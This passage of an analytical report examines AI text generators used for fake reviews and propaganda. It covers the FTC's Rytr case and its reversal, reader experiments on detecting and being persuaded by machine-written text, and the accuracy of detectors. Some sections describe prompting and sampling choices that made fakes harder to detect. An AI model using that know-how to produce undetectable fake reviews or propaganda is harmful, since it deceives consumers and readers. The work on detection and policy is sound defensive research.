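Withholding the generator also offers limited protection, because the paper explains the method in detail and a skilled team could rebuild the generator by fine-tuning BART, a publicly available language model. But rebuilding takes more work than downloading, so for a generator whose main purpose is to produce training data, sharing the data but not the model seems the better choice. GPT-2 and CTRL had many other uses, so their developers did not have to justify release by detection alone.

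### The Rytr case

A company that sells a text generator has a commercial reason to make it easy to use, including for people who want fake reviews. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to decide whether selling such a tool could itself be illegal.

Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, such as drafting emails, job descriptions and song lyrics. One function, "Testimonial & Review", generated reviews. The user entered a product name, a description or some keywords, chose a language, a tone and a level of creativity, and received up to three drafts. A $29 monthly subscription covered unlimited text from every function.

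In a complaint announced on 25 September 2024, the FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific and important details unrelated to what the user had typed, and would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted them. It said that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and another 114 had each generated more than 1,000. One account produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month.

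The complaint made two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices:

- Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, meaning that it gave other people what they needed to deceive consumers.
- Offering the service was unfair. A practice is unfair in law if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

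Both charges depended heavily on the FTC's claim that the review function had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning none or too little to matter.

Rytr agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to two on 16 December 2024. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred the company for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to" generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The ban did not cover Rytr's other functions, and its wording did not rule out a general writing tool that could produce a review on request.

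Consumer groups had supported the action during the public comment period. Truth in Advertising (2024) emphasised that users did not have to enter anything about their experience of a product. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that the design made misleading reviews by far the most likely use. The technology trade group TechNet objected that, by the same reasoning, the makers of word processors could be liable for what their customers wrote. MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr* reports that the FTC replied that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts.

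The two commissioners who voted against the order, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had already set out their reasons in September. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the tool had an obvious lawful use in helping customers draft honest reviews, which they could correct before posting. If the mere possibility of misuse made a product illegal, he wrote, pencils, printers and smartphones would be illegal too.

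Ferguson then looked at how courts had applied the "means and instrumentalities" theory, which dates from a 1922 Supreme Court case. In that case, a manufacturer falsely labelled its clothing as wool and sold it to shops, which passed the deception on to customers. Later cases concerned goods whose only real purpose was to break the law, such as boards that shops used for illegal lotteries. In Ferguson's view, Rytr fitted neither group, because it had made no false statement about its own product and its tool could produce honest text.

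He left open the possibility that sellers of such tools could be liable, but argued that if a product has both lawful and unlawful uses, the FTC must show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. He compared this to copyright law. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, which people could use both lawfully and to infringe copyright. In 2005, in a case against Grokster, it held that suppliers of file-sharing software could be liable if they distributed it to promote infringement.

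Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the unfairness charge. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any posted review that Rytr had generated. She also argued that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the customer that their own dog had begun to shed more. The customer could then correct the draft and post a more informative review. She thought a complete ban on review services went too far, even if Rytr had broken the law.

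The dissenters identified a gap in the evidence, but some of the use described in the complaint is hard to explain innocently. The account that generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies cannot have been drafting honest reviews from one customer's experience, whether or not its owner posted them, and such volumes arguably gave Rytr reason to suspect misuse. However, a few extreme accounts do not show how most subscribers used the function. Neither side had measured the share of honest use, although the claim of "no or de minimis" legitimate use depended on it.

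The FTC's position changed under the Trump administration. In July 2025 the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order in full. By then only two of the commission's five seats were filled, one by Ferguson, who had become chairman, and the other by Mark Meador. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first to implement the plan.

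The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the reasoning of the dissents. It concludes that the complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5, because it did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use or that anyone had published the reviews. It also finds that the complaint did not show that injury was likely or properly weigh that injury against the tool's benefits. The commissioners reasoned that, without a violation, the ban protected nobody and burdened innovation. Rytr consented to setting aside the original order.

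The commission did not base its reversal on new evidence about how people had used the tool. No court ruled on either decision, because the first was a settlement and the company had no reason to challenge the second. The legal question therefore remains open, and a later commission could return to the earlier view.

Both sides in the dispute had to weigh a tool's benefits against its misuse, as in the offset argument, but the benefits were different. Holyoak and Ferguson pointed to the time honest reviewers save and the extra reviews other customers can read, rather than to better detectors. This is a stronger defence for a commercial writing tool because the benefits come directly from ordinary use and don't depend on anyone collecting the fake reviews, training a detector on them and persuading a platform to run it.

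### Laws against fake reviews

Fake reviews remained illegal after the Rytr order was set aside. About five weeks before the complaint, the FTC issued a rule that bans businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. The rule took effect in October 2024. It concerns what a review misrepresents, so a business that posts praise from an invented customer can break the rule whether or not it used a text generator.

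This approach avoids the problem that divided the commissioners in the Rytr case, because a review by a customer who does not exist has no lawful use, while a writing tool may have many. It is difficult to enforce because the FTC has to find the fake review and connect it to a business. Acting against a tool's supplier could stop thousands of fake reviews at once, but it could also take a useful tool away from honest customers.

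British law goes further in regulating suppliers and platforms. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on reviews took effect in April 2025, bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, and also bans offering businesses services that help them do so. A company that advertised a generator to businesses as a source of fake customer reviews could plausibly break this rule without posting anything itself. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a general writing assistant like Rytr's.

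The Act also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. This gives review sites a legal reason to look for fakes, which bears on the fourth premise of the offset argument. But the Act does not require them to use a detector trained on synthetic text, and a site may do better by checking whether the reviewer bought the product.

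## Experiments with readers

The offset argument assumes that control makes deceptive text more plausible. Researchers have tested plausibility by asking readers whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text is credible, and whether they agree with its claim. Believing that a machine wrote a text does not necessarily make readers less likely to agree with it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by either an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not change how persuasive the messages were. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points.

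### Recognising machine-written text

Readers are bad at recognising machine-written text, at least when it is short. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues, who showed true and false tweets to 697 people in five countries. Twitter users had written some of the tweets, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had written the rest. Participants could not tell the human tweets from the machine-written ones. They were also slightly worse at recognising that a tweet was false when GPT-3 had written it, with a score of 0.89 compared with 0.92 for tweets by people. The difference is statistically significant, but participants recognised most of the false tweets in both cases.

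In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants used separate sliders to rate how likely it was that a person had written a news fragment and whether it seemed legitimate or fake. Across 2,318 judgements, fragments by six language models and fragments by people received much the same ratings on both. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so perhaps 50 of the judgements concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest difference. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the 1,054 participants reportedly judged at least five fragments each, which would make more than 5,000 judgements rather than 2,318. The result agrees with the tweet experiment but is only weak additional evidence.

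### Credibility and truth

Zellers and colleagues ran the best-known early test of a controllable news generator, Grover, in 2019. They used 100 articles of each of four kinds: news from reputable sites, articles Grover generated from the same headlines and other details, articles from propaganda sites, and Grover's rewrites of that propaganda. Three crowd workers rated each article from 1 to 3. Grover's ordinary news scored below human news, but its rewrites of propaganda averaged 2.42 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

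The trustworthiness question was "Does the article read like it comes from a trustworthy source?", which the researchers say emphasises style. Grover was trained on articles from sites that Google News lists, so it probably made the propaganda sound more like professional journalism. That helps a deceiver, but a reader can think an article sounds professional and still reject its claim. To check whether Grover's articles followed the headlines it was given, the researchers also had workers score each article's consistency with its headline. Grover's propaganda scored 2.64 out of 3 and the originals scored 2.85. Grover's articles mostly kept to the subject, though some of the gain in trust could have come from drifting towards milder claims.

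How well a generator deceives readers depends a lot on the human writing it is compared with. In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024), readers rated AI-written fake news about 20% lower for accuracy than human-written fake news. They misjudged 36.3% of the AI-written items and 49.6% of the human-written ones. The researchers suggest that one reason their result differs from that of the tweet experiment is that people's tweets contain grammatical errors that give fakes away, while news articles generally don't, whoever wrote them. If so, a generator has the largest advantage over sloppy human writing, which would also fit Grover's success with propaganda and its failure to match reputable news.

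People who want to deceive readers can also work with a model instead of publishing whatever it writes. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a competition at Penn State University. In the first phase, 110 people used tools such as ChatGPT to produce 252 fake news stories, and a panel awarded prizes of $500, $300 and $200 for the most persuasive and effective. Almost half the stories began with a false statement that the creator asked the model to expand. Many creators also asked for invented quotations from authorities or repeatedly told the model to make the story more believable. In the second phase, 84 other people each judged nine of the fakes and nine real stories without using the internet.

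These readers and GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, each identified about 60% of the fakes. GPT-4o was 68% better than people at recognising the real stories, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its training on recent online material.

The 60% figure probably overstates how well readers spot fakes. They knew that some stories were fake and tended to answer "fake", so they caught more fakes but also rejected more real news. The organisers had also picked unusual real stories so that nobody would already know them to be true. People reading an ordinary news feed get no warning and would probably miss more fakes.

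Readers did much better than GPT-4o on some types of story and much worse on others. When creators had corrected details such as odd names by hand, readers caught 38% of the text-only fakes and GPT-4o caught 77%, though the percentages imply only 13 such stories. With fake local news, readers caught 67% and GPT-4o 29%. But local knowledge does not always help. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), South Africans did well at recognising true news about their country but were worse at spotting AI-written fakes. They relied on what they knew about the events, while participants from elsewhere paid more attention to style and structure.

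GPT-4o's result is out of date. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested later models on 6,798 generated fake stories. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught about 95% of the stories that expanded a false statement, but only 61% to 66% of those that slightly misrepresented a fact. Every story was fake, so the test does not measure how often the model would reject real news.

### Propaganda and agreement

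*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) measured whether readers came to agree with a claim, using real propaganda as the benchmark. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. One stated that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point, and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style and structure. GPT-3 then wrote three articles per topic.

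In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the topics and said how much they agreed with each article's main point. They answered the same question about the other four topics without reading an article, which gave the researchers a control group.

| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
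| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from edited instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article per topic, from edited instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the propagandists, and with a little human help the difference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison in the last row is less fair because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best of three articles, whereas each topic had only one original propaganda article. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also exaggerates how persuasive the chosen article is. A propagandist could choose articles by judgement or pay for a similar survey, but would probably gain less than the table suggests.

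Agreement rose even though only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy. Goldstein and colleagues found that readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly for trustworthiness and writing quality. The claims were mostly about matters on which few Americans would have had firm views, and readers were asked about them right after reading the article, so some of the increase may reflect people repeating what they had just read.

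Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, ran a similar test with articles from a real propaganda site. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories. The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 Americans.

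Articles from both periods substantially increased readers' agreement with their claims. The copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Experienced partisan writers had produced the copied articles, so the machine-written versions roughly matched a fairly high standard. For this kind of propaganda, any benefit from the generator has to come from volume, speed or cost, because each article is no more persuasive than before.

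### Fake reviews

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested how well people and language models could pick out generated reviews. They first analysed the length, tone, punctuation and mistakes of real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Based on the results, they instructed ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, to use casual language, vary the length and include about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They also asked for hints of remembered experience, especially in complaints about breakages or late deliveries. The model wrote 25 reviews, which the researchers mixed with 25 from Amazon.

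The first of the three studies involved 288 British adults, recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. They had to imagine that they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department, and they judged all 50 reviews in random order, with information about the product alongside. Their accuracy was 50.8%, when guessing would give 50%. They tended to trust real and generated reviews about equally often, labelling 65.8% of the Amazon reviews and 64.2% of the generated ones as real.

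Participants' average confidence was 67 and was unrelated to their accuracy. Practice barely helped, and accuracy levelled off at around 51.5% after about 35 reviews. Regular users of language models did no better than people who had never tried one, while younger participants did slightly better than older ones.

In the second study, the researchers gave the same reviews to seven language models that were among the strongest in early 2025. Each model judged every review three times, and none scored above 50%. Grok-3 labelled everything as real, and ChatGPT o1 gave only one correct answer in 75 (1.3%) on the reviews it had written itself. On average, the models caught 9% of the generated reviews, compared with 35.8% for people. Meng and colleagues call this tendency to label reviews as real a "veracity bias". DeepSeek-R1, the exception, called almost half of the reviews fake, but it misjudged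 most of the real reviews and most of the generated ones.

These results concern general-purpose models that were given a plain question and not trained for the task. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which readers struggled to identify generated reviews but a model trained to detect them did well. They conclude that review systems everywhere are open to automated fraud unless they verify purchases. This goes too far, because platforms can also use trained detectors and look at when reviews arrive and which accounts post them.

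The third study looked at what made a review hard to judge. For people, the star rating mattered most. The higher the rating, the less often participants judged real reviews correctly (a correlation of −0.72) and the more often they judged generated ones correctly (0.75), because they suspected enthusiastic reviews whoever had written them. The models relied more on length. They did better on longer real reviews (0.85) and worse on longer fakes (−0.47), as would happen if they treated detail as a sign of authenticity.

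People's suspicion of praise gives some protection against a business that boosts its own ratings, but none against one that posts fake complaints about a competitor. Meng and colleagues found that fake negative reviews were especially likely to fool people. The exact correlations may not hold elsewhere, because there were only 25 reviews of each kind and all the fakes came from one model and one set of instructions.

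In these studies, "fake" meant machine-written and "real" meant taken from Amazon. Nobody checked whether the Amazon reviewers had used the products. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study which found that at least a tenth of product reviews on such platforms were probably fake. At that rate, two or three of the 25 "real" reviews would be dishonest. The experiment therefore tests whether people can recognise machine-written reviews, but provides little evidence about whether they can recognise dishonest reviews written by people.

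It also didn't measure whether anyone would buy the product. Meng and colleagues leave that to future research, and point to earlier studies suggesting that generated reviews might reduce trust and people's intention to book a hotel. If so, fakes could harm honest sellers on the same site by making shoppers doubt every review. *First Impressions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment comparing how genuine customer reviews and AI summaries of reviews affect purchase intent. A faithful summary of honest reviews doesn't deceive buyers, so the results are a poor guide to how fakes would affect them.

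### How large and lasting the effects are

The most thorough recent measurements of AI persuasion come from conversations with chatbots, not from articles or reviews. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. In the first two experiments, the models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite competitive debaters raised it by 8.3 points and crowd workers by 4.7.

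Much of the models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can deliver. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims. This is worrying for fake news too, because a generator can add invented details to an article as easily as true ones.

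When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. A model increased donations by 21 pence on average and professional fundraisers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

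Articles and reviews cannot answer a reader's objections, and they seem to persuade less than conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the fixed messages shifted opinion by about 7 points, which may not be small by the standards of political campaigning. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people.

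The 19-point increase for GPT-3's propaganda can't be compared directly with the 7 points, because it uses a different measure. Goldstein and colleagues measured the share of people who agreed. On their scale, each step, such as from "neither" to "agree", is worth 25 points out of 100. If 19% of readers each moved up one step and nobody else changed, the average would rise by less than 5 points.

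All these experiments also showed the text to people who had agreed to take part. In ordinary life, a person has to come across a false article and choose to read it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the UK were less willing to take part in political outreach when it aimed to persuade them. The US result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI is unlikely to cause lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion, partly because most people will continue to consume little political news.

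This objection is weaker for reviews, which shoppers seek out when they are about to spend money. A fake review also needs to influence only one decision, perhaps within minutes, so it matters less that persuasion fades over months. But shoppers usually see many reviews together, along with an average rating and sometimes a verified-purchase mark, while participants in Meng and colleagues' study judged reviews one at a time.

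### Control and fluency

To isolate the effect of control, an experiment would show readers equally fluent texts from the same generator, some steered towards an attribute and some not, and ask which they believed. Few studies have used a design close to this. When Grover rewrote propaganda, it changed the style, the wording and to some extent the message at once. Meng and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to imitate real reviewers' habits, including their mistakes, but did not also test reviews generated from a simple prompt, so their results do not show whether the instructions helped.

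Participants caught fewer of the generated reviews with low star ratings, so choosing the sentiment of a fake review may affect how many people believe it. But the low-rated reviews may also have differed from the others in length and detail. A better test would use generated reviews of one product at every rating, all of the same length.

Goldstein and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how much persuasion is lost when control fails. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended claim. Leaving them out raised average agreement from 43.5% to 45.6%, which implies that agreement among people who read those two was only about 27%, close to the 24.4% among people who had read nothing. The effect of the researchers' edits to the instructions is harder to interpret, because the edits stated the claim more clearly and also gave GPT-3 better-written examples, changing control and fluency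 together.

An article that fails to make its intended point is therefore nearly useless to a propagandist, however well it reads. But a person can find such articles by reading them, as one person did here with all 18. More accurate control would save that work, which is trivial for six articles but considerable for someone who publishes thousands.

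## Detectors trained on a generator's own output

Readers often do no better than chance at recognising machine-written text, so software must do better if detectors are to offset the risks of text generators. The strongest early evidence that it can comes from Zellers and colleagues, who found in 2019 that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy.

### Grover against its own articles

The researchers had Grover write a new body for each of 10,000 news articles from April 2019, a month that its training data did not cover. They used another 10,000 articles from the same month as human-written examples. The training set contained 5,000 generated and 5,000 human-written texts. Of the remaining 10,000 texts, they used 2,000 to choose settings and 8,000 for the final test.

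To turn the generator into a detector, the researchers put a marker at the end of each article and added a single layer, which converts the model's internal activations at that point into a label, "human" or "machine". They did the same with GPT-2 and with BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. They also tried FastText, a much simpler classifier based on words and short phrases. The table gives each detector's accuracy against three sizes of Grover, where guessing would score 50%.

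| Detector and its parameters | Generator with 1.5 billion | Generator with 355 million | Generator with 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT, 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover, 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| FastText, 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

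Grover detectors scored 90% to 92% against generators of their own size. The 355-million-parameter detector scored 79.5% against the largest generator, while the largest detector scored 98.7% against the 355-million-parameter generator. A defender whose model is smaller than the one generating the fake text is therefore at a serious disadvantage.

Size also accounts for much of Grover's lead over the alternatives, none of which had more than 355 million parameters. A Grover detector of that size beat GPT-2 by about 9 points, and increasing it to 1.5 billion parameters added another 12. The lead is slightly uncertain because the paper's summary gives 73% for the best alternative, but its detailed results give 70.1% for that detector against the largest generator.

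The task was easier when the detector received two articles with the same headline and details and only had to identify the machine-written one. The largest Grover scored 98.8% in this setting. A platform would rarely have such a pair, though, and normally has to classify each article separately.

These figures also assume that the defender has 5,000 articles from the deceiver's own generator. A platform is more likely to have a few, perhaps from an account it has blocked. Zellers and colleagues tested this case by combining 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover with thousands from a smaller one. Accuracy was about 78%. Without the smaller model's articles, it stayed around 50%, no better than guessing.

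Training on text from a weaker generator raised the detector's accuracy about two-thirds of the way from chance to 92%. This is good evidence that synthetic text can help defenders prepare for a generator they have barely seen. But the two generators had the same design and training data, so text from an unrelated model might help less.

### The traces that sampling leaves

Generated text differs from human text partly because of how a generator picks its words. At each step, a language model gives tiny probabilities to thousands of unsuitable tokens, and these add up. If the generator samples from the full list, it will sooner or later pick an odd word. It must then continue from text unlike anything in its human-written training data, and is likely to drift further. Researchers call this problem exposure bias. When Grover sampled from the full list, it gave its own words lower probabilities,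 on average, than the words in human writing, and the gap grew over the length of the article.

Developers usually prevent this by excluding unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, the generator ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that group. With p = 0.96, the excluded tokens together have at most a 4% probability.

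The text then reads better, but the cut leaves a trace of its own, because people do sometimes use unlikely words. If the model's probabilities match human writing reasonably well, each human word has about a 96% chance of falling inside the group. The chance that all n words of a human text do so is about pⁿ. For 100 words:

0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%

The chance that a person would write 500 words without using any that the generator excludes is less than one in 700 million, whereas the generator never uses an excluded word. A long article without any excluded words is therefore almost certainly machine-written.

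A defender would need the generator's own probabilities to apply this test exactly. Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover was so good at detecting its own text because it could best locate the cut. BERT ranks words differently, so it is less able to detect the missing words. Detection was hardest with p between about 0.94 and 0.98. Above that range the generator used too many odd words, and below it the cut became too easy to detect.

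Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidate tokens at every step and tends to overuse common words. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020) describes GLTR, a tool that colours each word according to how predictable it is. GLTR raised untrained readers' accuracy at recognising synthetic text from 54% to 72%.

The same survey casts doubt on the idea that a generator is its own best detector. OpenAI found that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, recognised text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and did better than a GPT-2 detector of equivalent capacity. Training the RoBERTa detector required examples of GPT-2's text but not access to GPT-2 itself, which supports sharing a generator's text while keeping the model private.

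### Other generators and steered text

A deceiver may use a generator that the detector wasn't trained on, or steer the output of one that it was. Stiff and Johansson (2021), in *Detecting computer-generated disinformation*, tested both cases at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their detectors included the largest Grover model and OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2's output. Humans wrote half of the texts in each test.

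| Machine-written text in the test | Grover detector | OpenAI's RoBERTa detector |
|---|---|---|
| News by the largest Grover | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| The same, steered towards military topics with PPLM | 86.0% | 94.0% |
| Text by CTRL | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Text by GPT-3 | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| Yelp-style reviews by GPT-2 | 68.4% | 91.7% |
| The same, steered to be negative with GeDi | 50.8% | 87.1% |
| Tweets by GPT-2 | 54.0% | 66.6% |

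Grover's detector performed well on news generated by Grover and much worse on everything else, including text from GPT-3, a far more capable model. RoBERTa performed better on unfamiliar text, but neither detector was reliable on tweets.

Sampling helps to explain why tweets are hard to classify. Stiff and Johansson mostly used p = 0.95, at which a human post of 20 tokens has a 36% chance of containing no excluded word, so the absence of unlikely words is weak evidence that a machine wrote it. When they joined ten tweets together, the accuracy of their best tweet detector rose from 82.2% to 98.9%. A platform could join all the posts from one account in the same way, if the account did not mix human and machine writing.

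Steering with PPLM did not make text harder to detect, but the researchers steered only gently, with one to three adjustments per token, and noticed that PPLM sometimes failed to change the topic. GeDi changed the text more convincingly and usually made detection harder. Using it to steer towards negative sentiment lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.1% on answers to questions and from 69.3% to 58.5% on Reddit comments.

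Tweets were an exception, because RoBERTa did better on the negative ones (73.7%) than on unsteered ones (66.6%). The negative tweets were longer, at 37 tokens on average compared with 21, which probably helped. The cause of GeDi's effect on other texts is also uncertain, because the researchers combined GeDi with a penalty on repeated words that they did not use with PPLM. Better control may make text harder to detect, but these tests don't isolate its effect.

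Extra synthetic training data had mixed effects. Stiff and Johansson trained a copy of the RoBERTa detector further on news, tweets and Reddit comments, which raised its accuracy on ordinary tweets from 66.6% to 82.2%. On tweets that GeDi had steered to be negative, the retrained detector scored 67.0%, while the original scored 73.7%. The extra training had made it worse at recognising a variation on its training text, and a deceiver who steers a generator produces such a variation.

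Detecting generated reviews also requires a lot of training data. Jawahar and colleagues found that a RoBERTa detector needed about 50,000 human and 50,000 generated Amazon reviews to reach 90% accuracy when GPT-2 used top-p sampling. They read 100 machine-written reviews that a detector had misclassified as human-written. Of these, 73 were fluent enough to confuse people too, and 27 of those 73 were very short, with a median length of 24 words.

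### Detectors and models in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors rarely mistake human-written news for machine text. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) tested several detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, before the first GPT model. Binoculars classified 99.96% of the articles as human-written, GPTZero 99.88%, and Fast-DetectGPT 97.03%. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including news articles. A sample of 200 human texts is too small to show that errors are extremely rare, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of them.

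Even good detectors disagree about some published newspaper articles. Russell and colleagues gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 that Pangram had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI-generated. Since nobody knew which articles were actually AI-generated, the comparison doesn't show which detector was right.

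General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave each model a single document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully machine-written documents across 24 collections of texts, the same share as the detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, which had little to gain from finding that a general-purpose model was as good as its detector.

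This ability is new. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% at judging who had written the prose, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%. Some models could also identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model did so for more than 35% of texts from other developers' models.

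The results change the offset argument. In 2019, a platform had to collect thousands of examples and train a detector to recognise machine-written news. It can now use a general model instead, which costs about $27 per 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A new controllable generator therefore adds less to the defence than Grover did, unless its text is so unusual that existing detectors miss it.

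In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained RoBERTa detectors on different selections of the rewrites, setting each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

A detector typically caught 99.9% of a model version's rewrites when it had been trained on rewrites by that same version. When it had been trained only on earlier versions from the same company, it still caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, it caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) found a similar drop with a different detector,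 which scored 89% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, neither of which it had seen in training, but only 69% on GPT-5.

Training on fresh examples fixed most of the failures, which is the best recent evidence that synthetic text helps detect machine authorship. But covering every version at once was difficult. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

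They also tested Pangram 3.3.2, an earlier version that has since been retired. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. These results look much worse than those of Desai and colleagues, mainly because the task was different. A model that rewrites an abstract keeps a person's ideas and changes the wording, and Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. General models were also weaker on such texts. The six leading ones recognised 77% to 81% of the machine prose that was based on human ideas.

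Propagandists rewrite existing stories, as DC Weekly's operators did, so a detector that scores well on fully machine-written articles may catch a smaller share of their material.

*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared New York Times articles with versions by six language models. Its simple detector, which measures how much a model changes a text when rewriting it, reached 53% accuracy. The paper takes this as a sign of how hard the task is, but about 86% of the test texts were machine-written, so a detector that always answered "AI" would have scored 86%. This result is more pessimistic than others but deserves little weight, because it reflects the detector's weakness more than the difficulty of recognising machine-written news.

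### When few articles are machine-written

Zellers and colleagues tested Grover on equal numbers of human and machine articles, which makes a detector look more precise than it would be where machine-written articles are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 92% of machine-written articles (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 92% of human ones (its specificity), and that 2% of all articles are machine-written. The share of flagged articles that a machine really wrote is:

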